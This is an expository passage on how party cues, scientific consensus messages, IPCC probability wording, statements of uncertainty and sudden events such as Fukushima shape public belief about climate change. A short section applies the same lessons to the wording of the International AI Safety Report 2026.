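In Zaller's account, attentive Republicans ignore Democratic messages. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue instead that hearing Democrats call for action on climate made Republicans more sceptical than they would have been if Democrats had said nothing. They combined nearly 200 polls into quarterly measures of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and annual measures from 1986 to 2014. They then used a computer to search news coverage for possible causes, including statements from each party's politicians. Scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, both among Republican voters and in the country as a whole.

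These series have the same weakness as the earlier regressions. Democrats talk most about climate when a bill is before Congress, which is also when Republicans attack it. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on almost 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assigned the messages at random, so differences between the groups could not come from politicians following opinion. They conclude from the polls and the experiment together that cues from the opposing party are important in shaping scepticism about climate change. However, the participants were volunteers rather than a cross-section of voters, and seeing a single message in a survey is very different from following the news for ten years.

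In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula use their findings to dispute the usual account of organised doubt. They say there is little evidence that the industry-backed misinformation campaign reached the public directly. They argue that conservatives mostly heard warnings about the climate, and that these came from political figures whose party and ideology they opposed. That may well be true of news coverage, but the think tanks still bear some responsibility because they supplied Republican politicians with many of their arguments.

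This appears to conflict with the quarterly regressions, in which Democratic statements raised national concern, but both results can be right. Suppose Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up a third of the public. If a run of Democratic speeches raises concern by 9 points among Democrats and 3 among independents but lowers it by 6 among Republicans, the national figure rises by 2 points while the gap between the parties widens by 15. Something similar happened during the 1997 Kyoto debate, when the national average hardly moved.

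Depending on their party, politicians should also be able to persuade people to accept a scientific finding. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs tested corrections from different speakers and found that the most persuasive came from Republicans who spoke against their party's interest. The size of the effect depended on the listener's party. They conclude that publicising Republican leaders who accept the scientific consensus could narrow the gap between the parties. But such leaders are scarce, since a Republican who publicly accepts the consensus risks losing the voters the message is meant to persuade.

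### Telling people that scientists agree

Scientists have tried to reach the public without politicians, mainly through consensus messages such as the statement that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Druckman, Bayes and Bolsen (2019), in *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion*, describe this agreement as rare in science but note that the public has not fully endorsed it. Telling people that experts agree ought to help if they doubt the finding because they think experts are divided.

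In 2015, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed a model in which perceived scientific consensus is a "gateway belief". When people learn that scientists agree about climate change, they first raise their estimate of that agreement. They then become more worried about warming and more likely to believe that it is happening and that humans cause it, which increases their support for action. In an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, consensus messages raised the average estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. The same group repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in 2019, and the results again supported the model.

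Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published the largest international test in 2024, with 10,527 participants in 27 countries. It shows how much of the message's effect remains at each step. The effects below are in standard deviations, so that questions with different scales can be compared. The last column shows where the average person who read the message would rank among 100 people who did not, with 50th place meaning no effect.

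| What the researchers measured | Effect of the message | Rank among 100 non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry | 0.05, possibly due to chance | 52nd |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | 50th |

A second message, which added that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better. The participants were volunteers recruited online, so the averages may not match those of whole populations, but other studies have also found that such messages change people's perception of the consensus much more than their own beliefs. A 2022 review by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, and found an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief.

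These results fit the model loosely. The messages moved belief in the predicted direction, about a fifth as much as they moved perceived consensus. But the experiments cannot easily show that the change in perceived consensus caused the change in belief. Although participants were randomly assigned to read the message, those whose estimates of the consensus rose most may have been the readiest to believe in warming anyway. In 2018, John Kerr and Marc Wilson examined which change came first by questioning New Zealand students repeatedly over several months. Students' perception of the consensus did not predict their later belief in climate change, but their belief did predict their later perception of the consensus. People may partly infer what scientists think from their own beliefs.

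Researchers are much less certain how long the effects of consensus messages last than how large they are at first. In most experiments, participants answer questions minutes after reading the message, when they can simply repeat the figure it gave. In a study published in 2020, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues questioned people again a week later and still found an effect, but a week is short compared with lags that run to decades. At the national level, Brulle and colleagues concluded that the effects of communication on concern were short-lived, and that high concern lasted only as long as heavy coverage and active statements from politicians continued.

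In the 27-country study, consensus messages worked better on people with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists, who had underestimated the agreement among scientists more to begin with. In a survey experiment on a nationally representative American sample, partisans who knew little moved towards the consensus, but knowledgeable partisans moved further apart. When the researchers added a claim that politics had tainted the science, the less knowledgeable no longer moved towards the consensus. In Zaller's terms, people have no reason to resist a statement from scientists until a politician links it to a party.

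### Protecting an identity, or trusting different people?

Researchers have long disputed why knowledgeable people are more divided than others. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes the division to identity-protective reasoning. One person's beliefs about the climate will not change it, so being wrong does that person almost no harm. Disagreeing with friends, relatives and fellow churchgoers can be very harmful, however, when the issue signals which side a person is on. In his account, it therefore makes sense for people to use their reasoning to defend their group's position, and those who reason well do this better.

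In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that the people who scored highest on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided over climate change along cultural lines. If people doubted climate change because they could not follow the science, these high scorers should have been the most worried and the most united. In another experiment, Kahan's team showed people the career details of a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. Whether participants regarded him as an expert on climate depended heavily on whether his position suited their outlook. By this account, people decide who counts as an expert after hearing what the expert says, so messages about the scientific consensus have little hope of persuading them.

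James Druckman and Mary McGrath replied in 2019 that much of this evidence has another explanation. People may be trying to get the right answer but differ about whom to trust. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that humans are the main cause of warming, and then hear a climate scientist say that humans are. Ann thinks scientists would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Ben also thinks scientists would say so 90% of the time if it were true, but 80% of the time if it were false, because he believes their grants depend on it. His odds become 9 to 8, a probability of 53%. Both have reasoned correctly from their different assumptions about scientists.

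The same arithmetic can produce a backlash. Suppose Ben thinks Democratic politicians are more likely to make a fuss about climate when the evidence is weak, and would give a certain speech 40% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. One speech lowers his confidence in the claim from 50% to 40%. A second, if he treats it as independent of the first, lowers it to 31%. The more political news Ben follows, the more sceptical he becomes, while Ann moves the other way. The beliefs of attentive people diverge, as in Kahan's data, even though neither Ben nor Ann is protecting an identity.

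To separate the two accounts, researchers need evidence that has no source for people to trust or distrust. Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table of invented results, described to some as a skin-cream trial and to others as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly. They read the handgun table correctly much more often when the right answer suited their politics, which different levels of trust in scientists cannot explain.

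Different prior beliefs might still explain the result. Someone with good reason to think that such bans fail would sensibly double-check a table that seems to show they work, and would catch a misreading that others missed. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Their finding weakens Kahan's claim that numerical skill makes the bias worse more than it weakens the simpler claim that people defend what their group believes.

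How to shorten the lag depends partly on whether identity or distrust keeps people from accepting a finding. If identity is the obstacle, further evidence will not help until accepting the finding stops looking like disloyalty, whereas distrustful people should be persuaded by the same evidence from a more credible speaker. Benegal and Scruggs's results with Republican speakers fit both explanations, because a Republican who accepts the science makes acceptance look less disloyal and is also more believable, having nothing obvious to gain. Tesler's evidence on conservatives in the 1990s fits both too. Scientists had not yet become associated with the other side, so conservatives had neither an identity to defend nor a political reason to distrust them.

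### Where each influence is stronger

Politicians have the most influence on people who follow politics, when party leaders openly disagree about an issue. In the United States, party leaders have disagreed this way about climate change since about 2000, and politicians have mainly influenced people's beliefs and how much they worry. Recessions and wars also lowered concern, and the statistical evidence that politicians mattered more than the economy is weak.

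Scientists have the most influence when political leaders are silent or agree, because the news then reports their findings without linking them to a party. American opinion on warming before the late 1990s fits this pattern. Opinion on ozone probably does too, although no polls by party exist to confirm it. Once the parties have split, scientists can still correct people's estimates of how much experts agree, including among conservatives, but this changes people's own beliefs much less, and their support for action little or not at all.

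People who pay little attention to politics miss most messages from both politicians and scientists. They respond to consensus messages in experiments because researchers make sure they read them. The 27-country study found the largest effects among people who were least familiar with the message. This suggests that a statement of scientific agreement is most effective early, before most people have heard it and before politicians have given them a reason to reject it. Whether it is still early enough for AI depends on what party leaders have already said. No experiment has followed people long enough to find out whether hearing from scientists first protects them from politicians' influence once politicians take sides.

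## What do readers think "likely" and "high confidence" mean?

Consensus messages state a single finding without a qualifier, but most findings in an assessment come with one, such as "likely" or "high confidence", which the IPCC has defined. Few readers know the definitions. When researchers asked people in 24 countries what the IPCC meant by its probability words, the respondents' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

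### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's current wording rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which revised earlier guidance. It gave authors one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale is calibrated language, meaning that each term stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
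|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, including "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance counts as "likely" as well as "very likely". In conversation, though, someone who calls rain likely usually means it is not close to certain.

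The IPCC used two of these terms in one sentence of its 2007 report. It said that average Northern Hemisphere temperatures in the second half of the twentieth century were "very likely" higher than in any other half-century of the past 500 years, which means a chance of at least 90%. It called them only "likely the highest" in at least the past 1,300 years, which means a chance of at least 66%. The second claim has to be less certain, because a half-century that was the warmest in 1,300 years was also the warmest in the last 500.

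Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust. They then rate the agreement within the evidence and among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. Two small studies with similar findings might count as limited evidence with high agreement, and the authors would then have to decide whether they could assign a confidence level.

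Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". For example, after thousands of tosses, an expert can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The expert might also guess 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with very low confidence. When IPCC authors give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

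### What readers took the words to mean

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give the probability they thought the authors intended, then the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

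The table gives the median answers, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

| Term | Official range | Words in the text | Words and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The medians for the positive terms look close to the official ranges, but individual answers varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70% in the sentence about the last 500 years. Only 3% of those who saw the words alone gave lowest and highest values for "very likely" that both fell inside the official range. Access to the table of definitions raised this to 6%. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

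These volunteers were mostly students and others around one university. The general public's estimates seem to be even closer to 50%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that in the team's research, the average estimate was 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely".

The largest test, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One group saw them as the IPCC prints them, with the definitions in a separate table, and the other saw the numbers next to each term. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

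| Term | Answers inside the official range, words in the text | Answers inside the official range, words and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Some of the difference in scores between terms comes from the width of their ranges. If every value from 66% up counts as "likely", a person answering at random would be right 34% of the time, so the score of 38% is hardly better than chance. The range for "very likely" is only 10 points wide, so its score of 19% is about twice what random answers would produce. The low scores for the extreme terms therefore don't mean that people understand them worst.

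Translation is another source of error. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more. In the 2014 experiment, adding numbers also made answers more similar across languages.

### Did prior beliefs matter?

In the 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between how volunteers read the terms and their questionnaire answers about the environment, climate change and the free market. Volunteers who were more concerned about the climate tended to give higher figures for "very likely", but not for the other terms.

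The team repeated the test in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. This time people's readings were associated with their ideology and their views on climate change. The national sample probably included a wider range of opinion than the university one, which would make such a link easier to detect. But adding numbers improved understanding regardless of people's views. Misreading is therefore easier to correct than the party divide, which more information has often widened.

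### Why estimates drift towards 50%

Readers' estimates drift toward the middle partly because the scale ends at 0% and 100%. When a phrase means a 95% chance, a reader can overestimate it by at most 5 points but underestimate it by as much as 95. Misreadings in both directions therefore tend to lower the average estimate, and near zero they tend to raise it.

An average can also be far from nearly every reader's answer. If 70 people in 100 take "very likely" to mean 80% and the other 30 misunderstand the sentence and answer 20%, the average is 62%, though no one gave an answer near that. The Illinois results, with a median of 86% and a quarter of readers below 70%, suggest a long tail of such low answers.

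Readers may also mix in their own opinions. The researchers asked readers what the authors meant, not what they themselves believed, but Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the 2014 experiment for SciDev.Net, that some people may be unable to suppress their own views. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that heatwaves will become more frequent and reads that the IPCC considers it very likely. An answer halfway between 40% and 95% would be about 68%. Mixing the two in this way would explain why many people missed the official range even when it was printed in front of them.

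The everyday meanings of words such as "likely" are broader than the IPCC's. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) proposed definitions based on how people use the terms. Budescu reports that the team derived the new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of readers' interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

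If "very likely" were redefined to begin at 65%, more readers would interpret it correctly, but authors who were 95% sure would need another term to say so. The term would also mean different things in old and new reports. Printing the numbers beside the words avoids both problems.

### What a misreading does

British and Australian readers took "very likely" to include probabilities as low as 65%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty*. A reader who settles on 65% sees a 35% chance that the finding is wrong, when the term is meant to convey a chance of at most 10%. If the scientists were 95% sure, the reader's estimate of that chance is seven times theirs.

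This difference in interpretation can change a decision. Suppose a farmer can spend £1,000 on shade netting that will save £1,300 if heatwaves become more frequent and nothing if they do not. At a 90% chance, the expected saving is 0.90 × £1,300 = £1,170, so the netting is worth buying. At 65%, it is £845, so the farmer would do better to keep the money.

Readers who misread these terms can also miss progress in the science. According to Mother Jones, the IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 that humans were causing global warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The largest chance of error consistent with those terms fell from 34% to 10% and then 5%. But a reader who took "very likely" to mean 65% would have thought the IPCC was less certain in 2007 than it had been in 2001. By 2021 the IPCC was calling human influence unequivocal. The 2010 rules allow authors to state a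 finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so readers have no probability word to misread.

How much this lengthens the lag depends on how acceptance is measured. Someone who thinks there is a 65% chance that humans are warming the planet will probably still say yes when a pollster asks, and so count as a believer. But that person might worry less and accept less expense than someone who understood the figure as 95%. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured whether correcting the misreading changed worry or support for policy.

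### "Unlikely" and "high confidence"

Readers had more trouble with negative terms. When the text gave no numbers, the Illinois volunteers' median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The experiment's wording may partly explain this. To balance the terms, the experimenters had rewritten four sentences, including all three with "unlikely", and some became double negatives, which are harder to follow than the IPCC's usual wording. One said it was very unlikely that heatwaves would not continue to become more frequent.

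Because readers' estimates drift towards 50%, they underestimate probable outcomes and overestimate improbable ones. In 2007 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that a major system of ocean currents would undergo a large, abrupt change this century. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 41% would think the change at least four times as probable as the IPCC did. Misreading can therefore make the public complacent about probable dangers, but it could also cause undue alarm about a remote catastrophe.

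It is harder to assess how readers interpret "high confidence" because these experiments tested only the likelihood terms. The phrase is easy to read as a probability, and the IPCC once defined it as one. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, the volume on climate impacts from 2007, defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "low confidence" as about 2 in 10. Three years later, the IPCC told its authors in new guidance that confidence levels were not probabilities, so a journalist who still used the earlier definition would misread later reports.

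"Low confidence" is probably the riskier phrase. A reader told that scientists have low confidence that storms have become more frequent may conclude that storms probably have not. Under the current rules, the phrase means only that the evidence is thin or conflicting, which is as compatible with an increase as with no increase. Mastrandrea and colleagues asked authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and to explain why they included them.

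### Why the IPCC has not simply added numbers

The IPCC amended its guidelines in 2010, partly in response to the Illinois experiment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. The new guidelines, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, encouraged authors to give an exact range, such as 90–95%, instead of a word when they had enough information, but did not require a number beside every term. In 2014, Mother Jones found that the summaries for policymakers still defined the terms in a footnote.

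IPCC authors disagreed about whether to go further. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma and colleagues that the panel would do well to consider the 2014 findings. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because no delegate from the 195 countries had seriously objected to the existing terms. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the delegates understood the terms. People tend to assume that everyone means the same thing by "likely", so a delegate who misread it would have had no reason to object.

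Authors can have good reasons to use a word such as "likely" instead of a number. They may disagree about the exact probability but agree on a broad range, and a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They can still print the range that the word stands for.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Experts may also hesitate to give ranges because they fear that the public will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, that tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In the first, some people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty"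 and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Similar texts covered global warming and the number of tigers in India.

Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The average person who saw the range trusted the number more than did about 44 out of 100 people told of no uncertainty. For the vague statement the figure was about 29, and with no effect it would have been 50. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with the range, but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague statement.

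One experiment used immigration figures because immigration divides the British public. People hostile to immigration already trusted the figures less, but a statement of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range to the unemployment figure made it seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought highly of the statisticians, so they may have been more forgiving than most.

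Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, a range around a forecast of deaths did not significantly affect trust in the number or the source.

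Communicating uncertainty did not increase trust in either study, but the results do not show that ranges are always harmless. Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic experiment in which people shown a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists. An average effect near zero can also include opposite reactions. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

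The vague statement in these experiments was also less specific than "very likely", which at least indicates a direction and a degree. The results are a reason not to call a finding uncertain without saying more, but they do not show that calibrated words reduce trust.

Giving a range is different from reporting that experts disagree. Ten specialists who each say that a dam has a 10% to 30% chance of failing agree about how much they know. If five of them say 10% and five say 30%, the figures cover the same range, but the public learns that the specialists are divided. Neither team tested a message that reported disagreement. Such a message could reduce acceptance more than a range would, since people who hear that experts disagree have a reason to lower their estimate of the consensus. The IPCC's confidence scale combines evidence and agreement, so a reader who sees only "medium confidence"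 cannot tell whether the experts lack evidence or disagree about it.

### The wording of the AI report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses many of the same words as the IPCC. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues forecast that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Elsewhere they use "likely" for something surveys could measure today, estimating that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". Neither the summary nor the introduction ties "likely" to a range of probabilities or grades findings on a confidence scale like the IPCC's.

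A reader who thinks automation has a 55% chance and one who thinks it has a 95% chance can therefore both claim to have understood the sentence, and neither has an official figure to check against. If people read "likely" here as the Illinois volunteers did in climate reports, the typical reader would take it to mean about a two-thirds chance, but interpretations would vary widely.

Other phrases are even less precise about probability. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", and they use the same phrase for progress continuing at its current rate or accelerating dramatically. Policymakers can conclude that they should prepare for all three, but not which is most probable. Bengio and colleagues also report that several developers added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help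 novices with biological weapons. A developer could have written that whether it put the chance at 2% or 60%. The percentages in the summary can mislead because many describe something already measured, such as the 77% of software vulnerabilities that an AI agent identified in one competition, rather than the chance of future harm.

The writers have good reasons not to put a number on every risk. They warn that while there is solid data on AI-generated media and cyberattacks, the evidence on dangers that may arise from future systems comes mostly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They worked with forecasters on some predictions and note where economists disagree about jobs. In its guidance, the IPCC tells authors not to assign a confidence level when a process is too poorly understood.

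But the same guidance lets writers describe such cases by labelling evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. Bengio and colleagues could do that without estimating any probabilities. Where they do mean a probability, as with "likely", printing a range beside the word would let readers check their interpretation. It would also let researchers test whether the public had understood the finding, which they cannot do without knowing the intended meaning.

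## Do sudden events change beliefs more than accumulating evidence?

Sudden events attract far more attention than scientific assessments, but in most studies they change beliefs by only a few percentage points, and the change fades. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 had a much larger effect in some countries and almost none in others. Acceptance has changed more through slow growth over decades, although the causes of that growth are harder to identify. A series of AI incidents in the summer of 2026 coincided with a sharp rise in the share of American voters who want politicians to deal with AI, but other events in the same months could also explain the rise.

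### What a focusing event can do

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events strictly in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. The event must be sudden and relatively uncommon, and it must cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm must fall mainly on one area or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials have no chance to prepare an account of it first. Many events that people call focusing events fail one of these conditions. A drought builds up over months, and the Antarctic ozone hole had been growing for years before scientists reported it.

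John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some events lead to laws and others do not. In his account, three processes run largely independently. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out possible policies, and elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to do. A law becomes likely when all three coincide, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. An event can open the window by making a problem urgent. The window closes when the public loses interest, when officials feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

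Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 15 years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Legislators already knew that oil spills were harmful, but the accident made further delay hard to defend, and they had drafts to work from.

An event can therefore draw attention to a risk, change what people believe about it, move the parties' supporters apart or together, or lead to a law. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the oil spill led to a law even though people learned little about oil from it.

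### The summer of 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave in Washington and a drought across much of the country, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the world's warming was not natural variation. In the polls that Nisbet and Myers reviewed, the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from about four in ten in 1986 to nearly six in ten by September 1988.

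That is a large change for two years, but the two polls were too far apart to show how much of it was due to Hansen's testimony, the drought, or the news coverage that followed. Awareness also differs from other measures because people rarely forget that they have heard of something. It kept rising after reporters lost interest, while the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming fell from about a third in 1989 to about a quarter in 1997.

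The 1988 drought did not divide Republican and Democratic supporters, who were equally worried about global warming in 1990. It also had less effect on policy than it may seem. Governments set up the IPCC in November 1988, but they had begun planning it in 1987. Congress passed no limits on carbon dioxide.

### Floods, fires and heatwaves

Researchers have since studied hundreds of weather events. In *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019), Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether experiencing weather changes people's views on climate change. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme events. The papers were hard to compare because they measured both weather and opinion in many ways. Some relied on people's own reports of the weather. This can make weather appear to affect opinion when it doesn't, because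 people already worried about the climate may be more likely to remember a hot summer as abnormal.

Studies that use official weather records and large samples mostly find small effects. David Konisky and colleagues matched American surveys to storm records and found that extreme weather raised concern modestly, and only when it was recent. Using a panel of about 9,500 Americans surveyed in 2010 and 2014, Risa Palm and colleagues found that party and ideology predicted who changed their minds about climate change, but the weather people had experienced did not. However, a newer study of a British household panel, by Tobias Rüttenauer, found that people became more likely to believe in climate change after a flood or heatwave near their home, although they did not change their behaviour.

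Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied votes instead of survey answers, comparing support for costly environmental ballot measures in California neighbourhoods at different distances from recent wildfires. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 km of a fire, and the effect had almost disappeared at 15 km. Nearly all of the increase came from Democratic neighbourhoods, so a fire can widen the gap between parties while raising average support.

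Weather changes attention more reliably than it changes belief. Scientific American's *Weather Triggers Searches for Global Warming* describes a study by the economist Corey Lang, who compared Google searches in 205 American cities with local weather records from January 2004 to May 2013. People searched more for climate terms during extreme summer heat, long dry spells and winters with few cold spells. They also searched more when winter or spring was cooler than usual, and Lang suggested that some of these searchers were sceptics looking for confirmation. Searches rose in Republican areas during extreme heat or cold, and in Democratic areas when average temperatures changed. The data cover whole cities, so they cannot show which residents were searching. Such interest may also be brief, as after the "climategate" emails, when searches halved in six days.

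### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The accident fits Birkland's definition far better than a drought does. It also lets researchers compare countries, because people around the world saw the same pictures within hours.

The best-known figures come from a WIN-Gallup International poll conducted in 47 countries over the following weeks. In Japan, support for nuclear power fell from 62% to 39%. In Germany, where it was already unpopular, support fell from 34% to 26%. But the earlier figures come from asking people after the accident to recall their previous view, and some may have misremembered it or exaggerated how much it had changed.

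Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist avoided this problem by luck, because they had surveyed Swiss residents about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima accident. They questioned 790 of them again directly after it. Acceptance and trust had both fallen, but the people who had trusted the industry and its regulators most before the accident still tended to trust them most afterwards. The accident therefore lowered the average more than it changed people's positions relative to one another.

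Jan Goebel and colleagues (2015) used annual household surveys of the same people to compare Germany, Switzerland and Britain after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Environmental concern rose significantly only in Germany. It fell again, especially among Green voters and people who lived near the oldest plants, after the German government shut the oldest reactors and set a date for closing the rest. Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared Britain with Japan and likewise found that British attitudes to nuclear power hardly changed, while the Japanese lost much of their trust in its safety.

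The legal effects also varied, and they outlasted the surge in German concern. In June 2011 the German parliament voted by 513 votes out of 600 to close all nuclear plants by 2022. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a similar law in 2002, which Angela Merkel's coalition had weakened months before the accident. The policy was therefore ready, which fits Kingdon's account, and Merkel's change of position removed most of the conflict between the parties. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, while Britain kept its plans to build more.

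Opinion eventually shifted back toward nuclear power. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, about six in ten Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the closure was wrong. In Japan, a February 2023 poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found majority support for restarting reactors for the first time since the accident. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The change in Japanese opinion after the accident had lasted about 12 years, far longer than any change recorded in the weather studies.

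### Why people draw different conclusions from one event

The winter of 2011–12 was unusually warm in much of the United States. Aaron McCright, Riley Dunlap and Chenyang Xiao compared state temperature records with a Gallup poll taken that March. People in states with warmer winters were more likely to say that the winter had been warm. Whether they blamed global warming depended on their politics, their existing beliefs about the climate, and how much they thought scientists agreed, but the temperature in their state did not predict it.

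Responding like this can be rational, because a single event is usually weak evidence. Suppose a river floods a town in 2% of years in a stable climate and in 4% of years in a warming one. Because a flood is twice as likely in a warming climate, seeing one should double a resident's odds that the climate is warming. A resident who thought warming was 10% likely should move to 18%, and one who thought it was 90% likely should move to 95%. They still disagree almost as much as before. A third resident, who thinks floods are equally likely either way, has no reason to change their estimate.

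Ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the first resident's belief from 10% to 99%. An assessment combines evidence in this way, so it ought to change beliefs far more than any single flood. It usually doesn't, because few people read it and those who hear of it may not trust its writers. Everybody hears of a sudden event, but what they think it shows about the risk depends on what they already believed.

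Trusted leaders can determine how their supporters interpret an ambiguous event. The main German parties drew much the same lesson from Fukushima. American party leaders disagree about what to conclude from wildfires, which may help explain why California's fires swayed only Democratic neighbourhoods.

### What slow change adds up to

An event's effect has to last to match that of a slow trend. Suppose a flood raises acceptance by 5 points and half of the remaining effect disappears every six months. After two years, only 0.3 points are left. Even if a similar flood came every year, acceptance would never be more than about 7 points above its starting level. A trend of half a point a year would pass that level in 14 years and keep rising.

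Smoking is a good example of such a trend. In a Gallup survey in 1958, 44% of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. By 1968, 78% did. In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General had published a review of the research, which made front-page news. The case is hard to classify because a well-publicised scientific assessment can itself be an event. Warnings on cigarette packets and anti-smoking advertisements, which followed within a few years, also influenced beliefs. Still, a rise of 34 points in a decade is far larger than the effects in the weather studies.

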